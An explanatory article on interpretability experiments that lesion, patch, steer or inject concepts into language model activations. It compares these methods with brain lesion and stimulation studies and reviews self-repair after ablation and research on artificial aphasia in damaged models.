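# Lesion, stimulation and concept-injection experiments on language model internals

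## How researchers intervene on a language model's internals

Lesion, stimulation and concept-injection experiments change the numbers inside a language model while it processes text, to see how its output changes. A researcher may disable a part of the model, push its internal activity in a chosen direction, or plant a concept in that activity and ask the model whether it notices anything. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and borrows much of its reasoning from neuroscience. Physicians have drawn conclusions from brain damage since the nineteenth century, and in the 1930s surgeons began asking awake patients what they felt while a current ran through part of their cortex.

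### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model's own words therefore become part of its input, which matters when an experiment consists of asking the model a question.

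Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

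Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. Its query and key weights determine how much each position contributes, and its value and output weights determine what information the head moves. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

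Both parts add their results to a running activation, the residual stream. Writing h for the residual stream at one position, a layer does this:

h ← h + Attention(h at this and earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(h)

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all components share. Each component adds its output to the stream, so the final activation is the sum of the starting activation and every component's contribution, and an experimenter can remove any single contribution exactly. Later components then receive an altered sum, so their contributions change too. These changes sometimes offset part of the damage, which researchers call self-repair.

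After the last layer, a final matrix converts the activation into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Information flows only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so a change at one layer and position can affect only higher layers, at the same position and later positions. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, so many experiments read activations or intervene there.

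Training on next-word prediction alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Researchers can lesion and steer a base model like any other, but when they ask about its internal state, it only continues the text of the question.

### Three interventions

Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. It replaces the value c that a component computes with some other value r:

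c ← r

The component may be a head, an MLP, a single unit or one direction in the residual stream. The replacement value r may be zero, an average or a value from another input, and this choice affects what the result means. Researchers can also damage the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) multiply a weight matrix entry by entry with a random mask of zeros and ones, so a lesion of severity 0.25 deletes about a quarter of the weights. This damage affects every token position, whereas researchers can ablate an activation at a single position.

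In activation patching, researchers replace an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run of the same model. For example, they might run one prompt asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another asking the same about the Colosseum. They then rerun the Eiffel Tower prompt with one activation copied from the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this over many layers and positions gives a map of where the information travels.

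Steering leaves the existing activation in place and adds to it:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space, and α is the steering strength. Steering is the counterpart of electrical stimulation in neuroscience, although a steering vector's content is far more specific than a current's.

Concept injection uses the same addition and then asks the model about itself:

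h ← h + αv, followed by a question such as "Do you detect an injected thought?"

Lindsey (2026) named the technique concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that thoughts might be injected, and added the vector from just before the question through the reply. Control runs used the same prompt without the vector.

Steering and concept injection use the same arithmetic, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the results. Adding a vector for "bread" tends to raise the probability of the word "bread" in whatever the model is writing. When the model answers that it is thinking about bread, it may be reporting the concept that the vector added, or the vector may have directly made the word more likely to appear in the answer.

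### Building a steering vector

The usual recipe is a difference of means. The researcher collects prompts that involve a concept and prompts that do not, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the main variants. Activation Addition subtracts one prompt's activations from another's. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages this difference over many pairs of prompts, which reduces the effect of quirks in any one pair. Inference-Time Intervention works on individual attention heads instead of the residual stream. It trains a simple classifier on each head to separate true statements from false ones, then shifts only the heads that do this best. The difference of means remains popular because it is simple and works well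 enough.

For concept injection, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}.", recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses nearly the same procedure, with 152 neutral words as the baseline. The resulting vector contains any difference between the word's activation and the baseline average, which may include more than the intended concept.

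Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the mean activation for "bread" be (2, 1, 0) and the mean for other words be (1, 1, 1). The steering vector is

v = (2, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, −1)

Now take an activation h = (0, 2, 1) from some unrelated sentence. Steering with α = 2 gives

h + 2v = (0, 2, 1) + (2, 0, −2) = (2, 2, −1)

The middle number does not change, because "bread" and the other words do not differ there.

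To ablate the direction instead, the researcher first finds how much of v the activation already contains. That amount is (h·v)/(v·v), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Here h·v = −1 and v·v = 2, so h contains −0.5 of v. Subtracting that part gives

h − (−0.5)v = (0, 2, 1) + (0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 2, 0.5)

The result contains none of v: its product with (1, 0, −1) is zero.

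The same measure shows how strong the steering was. The average "bread" activation contains exactly 1 × v, the average for other words contains 0 × v, and the steered activation contains 1.5 × v. The steered activation is therefore further along the "bread" direction than the activation from a typical prompt about bread, and the gap grows quickly at higher strengths.

The dose depends on both α and the length of v. *Steering Awareness* leaves the vector at whatever length the data produce, while *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) rescales it to length 1 so that α alone sets the dose. In the example, v has length 1.41, and α = 2 with the rescaled vector would give about (1.41, 2, −0.41), a noticeably weaker push. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out that doses are still not comparable across layers or models after rescaling, because the size of the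 residual stream changes with depth and architecture. It proposes reporting the size of the push relative to the typical size of the activation it is added to. A common control is a random vector of the same length as v, which *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

### Damage and stimulation in the brain

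In 1861 the Paris surgeon Paul Broca examined Louis Victor Leborgne, who had lost his speech and had lived in the Bicêtre hospital for 21 years. Leborgne could say only the syllable "tan" and a few oaths, although, as *Jackson's Parrot* recounts, his intelligence seemed unimpaired and no paralysis affected his speech organs. At the autopsy Broca found a lesion in the left frontal lobe and inferred that articulate language was located there. He had just heard his colleague Ernest Auburtin describe a more direct test, which Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015) retell in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. Auburtin had pressed a blade lightly against the exposed frontal lobe of a wounded man, whose speech broke off in the middle of a word and returned when the pressure stopped.

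Broca reported ten further cases in 1863. In 1874 Carl Wernicke showed that damage to a different region, in the temporal lobe, could also disturb language. One of his patients was so badly affected that some people believed she was deaf. Lesion studies still rely mainly on the same reasoning, that if damaging a part removes an ability, the ability needed that part.

Damaging one part of a system can impair an ability even if the ability is not located there. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues mapped the lesions of Leborgne and two other famous patients onto the brain connections of 129 healthy adults. In all three cases the damage had cut fibres that lead to distant regions, so some of the symptoms may have come from disruption in those regions. Likewise, an attention head in a language model that only passes information along can seem as indispensable as one that computes it.

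From the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated in Montreal on epileptic patients under local anaesthetic, stimulating the cortex with an electrode to find the spots that set off their seizures. *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes what the patients reported. Current in the motor strip moved their limbs, which surprised them because they had not willed it. One patient, stimulated around the auditory area, heard a Beethoven symphony and accused Penfield of secretly turning on a radio. Others seemed to relive scenes from their past. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of the method, these scenes stopped when the current stopped and came back when it resumed.

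That is good evidence that the current caused the reports, but it is much less clear what the patients were reporting. Penfield thought that the current set off a scan of stored experience, but he warned that nobody understood what it did to the neurons, and he suspected that it suppressed their normal work. The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1967 that the scenes were constructions, closer to dreams than to memories. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, finds this view at least as good as Penfield's. A 14-year-old girl whom Penfield stimulated in 1934 heard people shouting, and she said that they were her mother and brothers only when asked. The electrode may have produced a sound, and the questioning may have helped to turn it into a memory. In controlled tests, stimulation at similar sites made patients more likely to "remember" faces and lines that nobody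 had shown them. Sjöberg considers the matter unsettled because there is no independent record of the events the patients described.

Reports about movement are easier to check. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues described seven patients in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*. Stimulating the parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move, and a stronger current convinced them that they had moved, though recordings showed no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move, but they firmly denied it. The self-reports were clearly wrong in both cases.

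### What is easier in a model, and what is not

Language models remove many of the practical obstacles that brain researchers face. Broca had to study the lesion that illness had caused in his patient, whereas Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions in five models, choosing the layer, component and severity each time. Researchers can undo the damage completely by restoring the original numbers. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same lesion and prompt should produce the same text each time, and researchers can compare it with the undamaged model's output on the same prompt. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah points out that researchers can also record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, with no laboratory work.

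Researchers can read and change a model's numbers without knowing what they mean. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls interpretability a strange science because its practitioners have complete access to the formal system and still understand it poorly. A version of Penfield's worry about the current also applies to models. A researcher knows exactly which vector was added, but may not know whether the model ever reaches the resulting state by itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with altered ones and found that common methods, including shifts along a single mean difference, moved activations outside their natural range. They add that this doesn't necessarily invalidate a finding, since some departures have no downstream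 effect. Roll and colleagues are similarly cautious. They treat the pattern of failures after a lesion as a stress test of the model, which may not reveal what the damaged part normally does.

Ablation tests whether a part of the model is necessary for a behaviour, provided that nothing else compensates for its loss. Patching and steering test whether the part's activity is sufficient to produce the behaviour, at least for the prompts and strengths that the researcher tried. Neither kind of result alone shows what the part normally does, because a model can respond to an artificial state through a mechanism that it never uses on ordinary text.

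When the behaviour is a self-report, the remaining question is whether the report depends on the state it describes. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if a different internal state would have led to a different description. Showing that the report changes with the intervention is not enough, because the reports of Desmurget's patients changed with the current even though their muscles had not moved.

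## Removing a component: what an ablation measures

An ablation study compares a model's output with a component working and with it disabled. The difference depends on how much the component matters, but also on the value the researcher puts in its place and how later layers respond to that value. Sometimes the later layers offset most of the damage, so a component with a large influence on the answer seems to do very little.

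### Choosing the replacement value

Whatever replaces a component's output is also an input to the later layers. The common choices are:

Zero ablation: c ← 0

Mean ablation: c ← the average of c over a reference set of inputs

Resample ablation: c ← the value of c on another input, drawn at random

Zero ablation is the easiest to carry out, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Suppose a component's output moves between 9 and 11 depending on the text. Replacing it with zero removes that variation, but it also removes the constant 10 that the later layers always received in training. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal to the next component. Mean ablation keeps the 10, the best general estimate of the output if its true value is unavailable. But a mean can be unnatural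 too. For example, a component that always outputs either −3 or +3 has a mean of zero, a value it never produces.

Resample ablation avoids this problem because every replacement activation comes from a real input. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) consider it probably the most principled choice. The results are noisy because each draw brings in information from an unrelated prompt, so researchers have to average over many draws. They average the effects of the replacements, whereas mean ablation averages the activations and then measures a single effect. The two results can differ when later layers respond nonlinearly.

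There is no fixed ranking of how much damage these methods do. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation did so much damage that the part of the model kept for a task needed more components to keep working well. But in image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that ablating to zero was significantly less damaging than ablating to the mean. Optimal ablation instead uses the constant that minimizes the model's prediction error, so that as little of the damage as possible comes from the choice of constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also distinguishes total ablations, such as zero, mean and optimal ablation, from partial ones, such as adding random noise to a component's value.

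Roll and colleagues used random weight masks, which are closer to a partial ablation. A masked component still produces output that depends on the text, but the output is distorted. The researchers repeated some lesions with other random masks, and the results did not depend critically on the mask. The location of the damage can matter more than its amount. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), random damage to 2% of a model left its answers largely coherent, while targeted damage of the same size did not.

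Removing a single direction, by the subtraction shown in the previous section, is more selective. It is a zero ablation of one coordinate, so it has the same weakness, which is that zero can be an unusual value. In the "bread" example, zero meant "not about bread" because the average for other words contained none of v. If ordinary text had averaged 5 along that direction, setting the coordinate to 5 would have been the better ablation.

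### The Hydra effect

A component's direct effect is how much its own output raises or lowers a token's logit, which researchers can calculate without disabling anything. An ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the resulting changes in later components. One would expect the total effect to be larger, because disabling a component should also harm whatever depends on it.

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the reverse for most layers and prompts. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from 15 other prompts and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the logit of the predicted token by more than in the intact model. They called this the Hydra effect,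 after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

They also found a second source of compensation. In the intact model, many late MLPs lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted this token, the MLPs lowered its logit less. Around the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, the two sources of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

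Kevin Wang and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model. Their task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the logit margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Wang and colleagues named these heads backup name movers.

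Chinchilla 7B could withstand the loss of a layer even though it was trained without dropout, the suspected cause. Dropout disables parts of a network at random during training, which could teach a model to cope with such losses. The robustness is puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so the parameters that provide it seem wasted.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on general text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They defined

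self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, self-repair could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's own contribution on another. In the second case, ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect showed no clear relation to the effect of ablation. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all this, and they identified two that contribute.

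One of them involves no compensating component. Before a model converts its final activation into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. In the simplest case, where no other component lies downstream, the correct logit changes by

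(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Take an original logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so this small rescaling has hidden more than a third of the loss.

The replacement value matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, followed only by LayerNorm, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's contribution to it had been positive. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the LayerNorm divisor during the experiment.

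Across models, the researchers estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where that effect is largest. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because some of the raw ratios were extreme. They treat the result as a sign that rescaling matters rather than as a precise estimate.

Rushing and Nanda call the other mechanism anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They found that a few neurons, the individual units of an MLP, often produced much of this effect, and that these neurons varied from prompt to prompt. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the most active neuron offset at least 10% of one head's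 direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair does have a single explanation, which generalises anti-erasure. In their view, later components already respond to the ablated part in the intact model, and the ablation only changes what they respond to. Earlier studies could not show this because deleting a part tests only one altered state, in which a component that switches on after damage can look the same as one that always responds in proportion to its input.

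Their method needs pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differs in a single detail. The part they disturb is the core, one or two neurons that carry much of the difference between the two. Let a be a core neuron's value on the prompt and a′ its value on the partner prompt. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. The researchers set the neuron to

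a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes true from false. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value, so the signal is inverted.

Every ordinary ablation then corresponds to some dose. Replacing the neuron's value with v gives

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For example, let a neuron have the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 3 and Δ = −4. Zero ablation gives λ = 2 × 3/(−4) = −1.5, which inverts the signal and makes it 1.5 times as large instead of removing it. If the average over the reference set is 3.4, mean ablation gives λ = 0.2, which is close to removal. For another pair with the values 3.2 and 2.8, however, the same average gives λ = +2, so mean ablation doubles the signal.

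Ahmad and colleagues found such cases in real models. Mean ablation was neutral on average when the reference set was balanced, but on single pairs the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of similar prompts was equally likely to leave the signal alone or invert it. In each case the data determined the dose, which may explain some of the noise in earlier self-repair studies.

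To measure how a later component responds, the researchers use a nested intervention, one change made inside another:

1. They run the prompt with the core set to dose λ and record the verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer words minus that of the wrong ones.
2. They run the partner prompt with its core at the same dose, measured from the partner's own normal value, and record the later component's value there.
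3. They put that value into the first run and record how far the margin falls.

The fall, E, is the later component's contribution at that dose. It is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it works against it. It also includes effects that pass through other components on the way to the output, which a direct effect would miss. Ahmad and colleagues propose that, for doses between −1 and +1,

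E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. The paper calls a component with a positive γ a relay and one with a negative γ a counterweight, because the latter's support for the answer shrinks as the core's signal grows.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and treats contributions as additive, which is only roughly true in a real model. The core contributes 3.0λ to the margin, where λ = 1 at full signal. The other parts contribute a fixed 3.0, and a counterweight contributes 0.5 − 1.5λ.

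| Dose λ | Core | Other parts | Counterweight | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.25 | 4.25 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| −1 (signal inverted) | −3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Removing the core's signal lowers the margin from 5.0 to 3.5, so the core appears to be worth 1.5 even though it contributes 3.0. The difference arises because the counterweight's contribution rises from −1.0 to +0.5. The counterweight follows the same rule before and after the removal, although the rise looks like compensation. Of the 1.5 increase, 1.0 is the loss of the negative contribution it made while the core was active, and only 0.5 is a new positive contribution.

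The figure of 1.5 correctly measures the net loss, but not the size of the core's contribution. A part can be important even if ablating it has a small effect, and apparent compensation may not be a response to damage. If a relay, 0.5 + 1.5λ, replaced the counterweight, ablation would overstate the core's contribution instead. The margin would fall from 8.0 to 3.5, and the core would appear to contribute 4.5.

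The half dose (λ = +0.5) distinguishes a counterweight from a true backup. A true backup would stay at −1.0 until the signal had almost gone, then jump to +0.5. It would give the same margins as a counterweight at λ = +1 and λ = 0, but at λ = +0.5 it would leave a margin of 3.5 instead of 4.25.

### The evidence for a standing response

Ahmad and colleagues tested the rule on true/false verdicts in the assistant versions of four models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). For each model, they used only the pairs in which it judged both members correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. Before intervening, they searched the weights for directions whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Most of these directions were single MLP neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or combinations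 of neurons.

The core was one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Inverting its signal removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total verdict margin. Inversion has a larger effect than removal (3.0 against 1.5 in the worked example), so these percentages are higher than an ideal ablation would give.

Of the 81 directions downstream of a core, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. One of the strongest counterweights was a Gemma neuron that promotes the word "wrong". Its effect, summed over true and false statements, was to lower the margin by 2.1 in the intact model and raise it by 1.1 when the core was fully inverted.

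A slope can be fitted even to a curved response, so the researchers tested for a straight line by fitting lines at doses +1, 0 and −1, then running the models at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines accounted for most of the variation at these new doses, with an out-of-sample R² between 0.65 in Mistral and 0.91 in Llama. This accuracy required separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value, the lines for Mistral did worse than guessing each direction's average.

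A slightly curved line fitted the new doses even better than the straight one, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not single out the straight line among smooth alternatives. This hardly matters for the argument about self-repair, since any smooth response is evidence against a sudden switch. The responses level off beyond full inversion, and the authors do not apply the rule there.

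Two further results suggest that the response comes from the trained model rather than the experiment. The base versions of the four models showed the same pattern, so post-training did not create it. The size of γ also correlated with how closely the core's output vector matched the weights through which a later direction reads the residual stream, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This match can be computed without running the model, but it does not distinguish counterweights from relays. It correlated about as strongly with the direction's contribution in the intact model as with γ.

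LayerNorm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the neurons checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping in the partner's value does not shorten the activation the way deleting a head does.

Ahmad and colleagues then studied the name-mover task in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the components. They used two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of them backups. The strongest of the seven by far was a head already known for copy suppression, meaning it lowers the logit of whatever token earlier layers favour. Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers also held the copy-suppression head fixed.

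### Whether dormant backups exist

This evidence covers true/false verdicts at one token position and ten heads on one task in a small model. The authors chose directions with readable links to truth words, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about models in general. They also state that their work does not rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and switches on only after damage.

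Gong and colleagues describe the backups in GPT-2 Small as dormant. They prove that testing components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and look for an increase. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

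Counterweights can produce that last pattern too. In the worked example, removing the core's signal causes a loss of 1.5 and removing the counterweight causes a gain of 1.0. These effects sum to a loss of 0.5, but removing both causes a loss of 2.0. So Gong and colleagues' method is good at finding the heads that matter after an ablation, but it does not show that those heads were idle before. The gradual response of the five backups that followed the dose rule is better evidence, and it suggests that those five were not idle.

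The release of copy suppression explains only part of the self-repair in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, and the rest of the model offset 0.97 logits of the loss. Copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing less, all the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the small remainder. Some of the 0.51 could still come from other counterweights, because the study did not test intermediate doses.

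Gupta and colleagues also found that the amount of repair depends on the model's size. They compared six Pythia models after removing retrieval heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to the margin in each. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the remaining components offset the entire loss and the margin ended up slightly above normal. In the largest, with 12 billion, the margin still fell by 0.38 logits. Part of the reason is that copy-suppression heads lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in the intact small model, against 0.2 in the large one, so the small model had more suppression to release. Ablation alone would make the retrieval heads look irrelevant in the small model and important in the large one, even though their direct contribution was the same in both.

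## Language deficits after damage: the artificial aphasia studies

Most of the ablations described so far were measured with a single number, such as the change in one answer's logit. Several research groups have instead generated free text from damaged models and compared the errors with those of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. They hope to infer what the damaged part does from the kind of error that results.

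### The types of aphasia

Clinicians classify aphasia by whether a person speaks fluently, understands others and can repeat what they hear. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases, often without word endings or function words such as "the", but understand fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little of substance, use wrong words or sounds, and understand poorly. People with conduction aphasia mainly have trouble repeating what they hear. People with anomic aphasia, usually the mildest type, mainly have trouble finding words.

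Roll and colleagues, citing clinical research on stroke recovery, argue that these types are not natural kinds, meaning categories that follow a real division in nature, as the chemical elements do. People with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms, and the boundaries between types depend on the test. The Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical examination, uses a repetition task to separate conduction from anomic aphasia, so the two are hard to tell apart when a person is telling a story. When speech-language pathologists marked the symptoms in 306 transcribed responses from people with aphasia, only 50 fitted a template for a classical syndrome. The true fit is probably better, because short transcripts leave out much of what a clinician would use, but a type is clearly a loose summary of a person's symptoms.

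### Damage aimed at one type

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers damaged one expert at a time by overwriting its weights with random numbers, then tested the model on syntax and meaning. For syntax, the model had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical variant, which the intact model did 75.4% of the time. For meaning, they correlated the model's ratings of sentence similarity with human ratings, and the correlation was 0.57 for the intact model.

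Damage to 1,020 of the 1,024 experts lowered the syntax score, usually by very little, and damage to 551 lowered the meaning score. One expert in the first layer had the largest effect on both. The researchers set aside four experts that ranked in the top 15 for both scores and damaged the others in batches. Damaging the top tenth for meaning cut the meaning score, a correlation, from 0.57 to 0.11. Damaging the top tenth for syntax cut accuracy on the syntax test from 75.4% to 57.4%, where chance is 50%. Asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with syntax damage wrote about a "classic classic classic classic classic" sandwich, and the model with meaning damage wrote about "the process of a process". Wang and colleagues liken the syntax deficit to Broca's aphasia and the meaning deficit to Wernicke's.

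Leaving out the shared experts makes the two deficits look more separate than they otherwise would. The researchers also report each batch's effect only on the ability it targeted, so the results do not show a double dissociation. They report no comparison with random damage of the same size.

They then froze the damaged experts and retrained the rest on everyday conversations, which raised syntax accuracy to 65.4% and the meaning correlation from 0.09 to 0.21. Retraining on examples from the tests raised the scores to 98.9% and 0.62, both higher than the intact model's. A damaged model that outscores the intact one has probably learned the test rather than recovered a lost ability, although Wang and colleagues compare the retraining to rehabilitation.

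An overlapping team added the missing control in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They trained OLMoE and OLMo, a similar model without experts, on transcripts from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech from people with aphasia and healthy controls. They used 313 samples of Broca's aphasia and 63 of Wernicke's. They ranked components by how much each contributed to fitting each type of aphasia, which they measured by multiplying each weight by its gradient and summing the results over training. They then damaged up to 2% of the components, starting with the highest-ranked, and compared this with random damage of the same size.

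Their outcome measure was the Aphasia Quotient, a score from 0 to 100 based on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that work in text. The undamaged models scored between 94.0 and 94.8, barely above the clinical threshold of 93.8, so even a small drop in score would count as aphasia. In both models, targeted damage lowered the score more than random damage did.

That result concerns severity, because the Aphasia Quotient does not show which type of aphasia a person has. The evidence about type consists mainly of sample replies to the question "How are you today?" With Broca damage, OLMoE answered "Yes". With Wernicke damage, OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." A classifier assigned between 80% and 95% of texts to the intended type, but those texts came from the models trained to write like patients, not from the damaged ones. The classifier also had only two options, so it would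 have labeled any garbled text as one type or the other.

The random control shows that the chosen components matter more than average ones, but not that they matter for one type of aphasia. A component that contributes a lot when a model learns to write like a patient may be important for all writing. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke components had very similar profiles on tests of grammar, and damaging either set led to similar scores. The two sets differed more in OLMoE, where Wernicke damage lowered the score faster. A better control would be to damage equally important components with no link to either type.

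### Scoring each symptom separately

*The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapts a short clinical test for systems that only read and write. The battery has four parts with five items each. The model writes a few sentences in response to prompts such as "Tell me about your first job", chooses one word out of six, answers yes-or-no questions such as "Are babies watched by babysitters?", and copies words and sentences exactly. A scorer then marks 19 features of the free text as present or absent, including anomia (trouble finding words), neologisms (invented words such as "blorf"), perseveration (inappropriate repetition) and missing function words. The battery does not assign a type of aphasia, because Roll, Kries and colleagues doubt that the types mean anything for a system without brain anatomy.

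The scorer is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers checked it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On 82 texts rated by two or three experts, the average kappa was 0.286 among the experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority verdict. Gemini therefore agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with one another, but agreement was low in both cases. These averages give more weight to symptoms that occurred often. An unweighted average would be 0.06 for the experts and 0.79 for Gemini, because it counts symptoms that never occurred as perfect agreement for Gemini.

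Roll and colleagues used this battery in the 2026 study whose random weight masks appeared in earlier sections. They tested five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about one billion parameters. Each lesion deleted between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. The matrix was either one of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) or one of the three feed-forward matrices (gate, up and down). The researchers scored 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms, including two extra ones for pauses. They scored 6,000 AphasiaBank responses in the same way, 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. They left out the pauses when they compared people with models.

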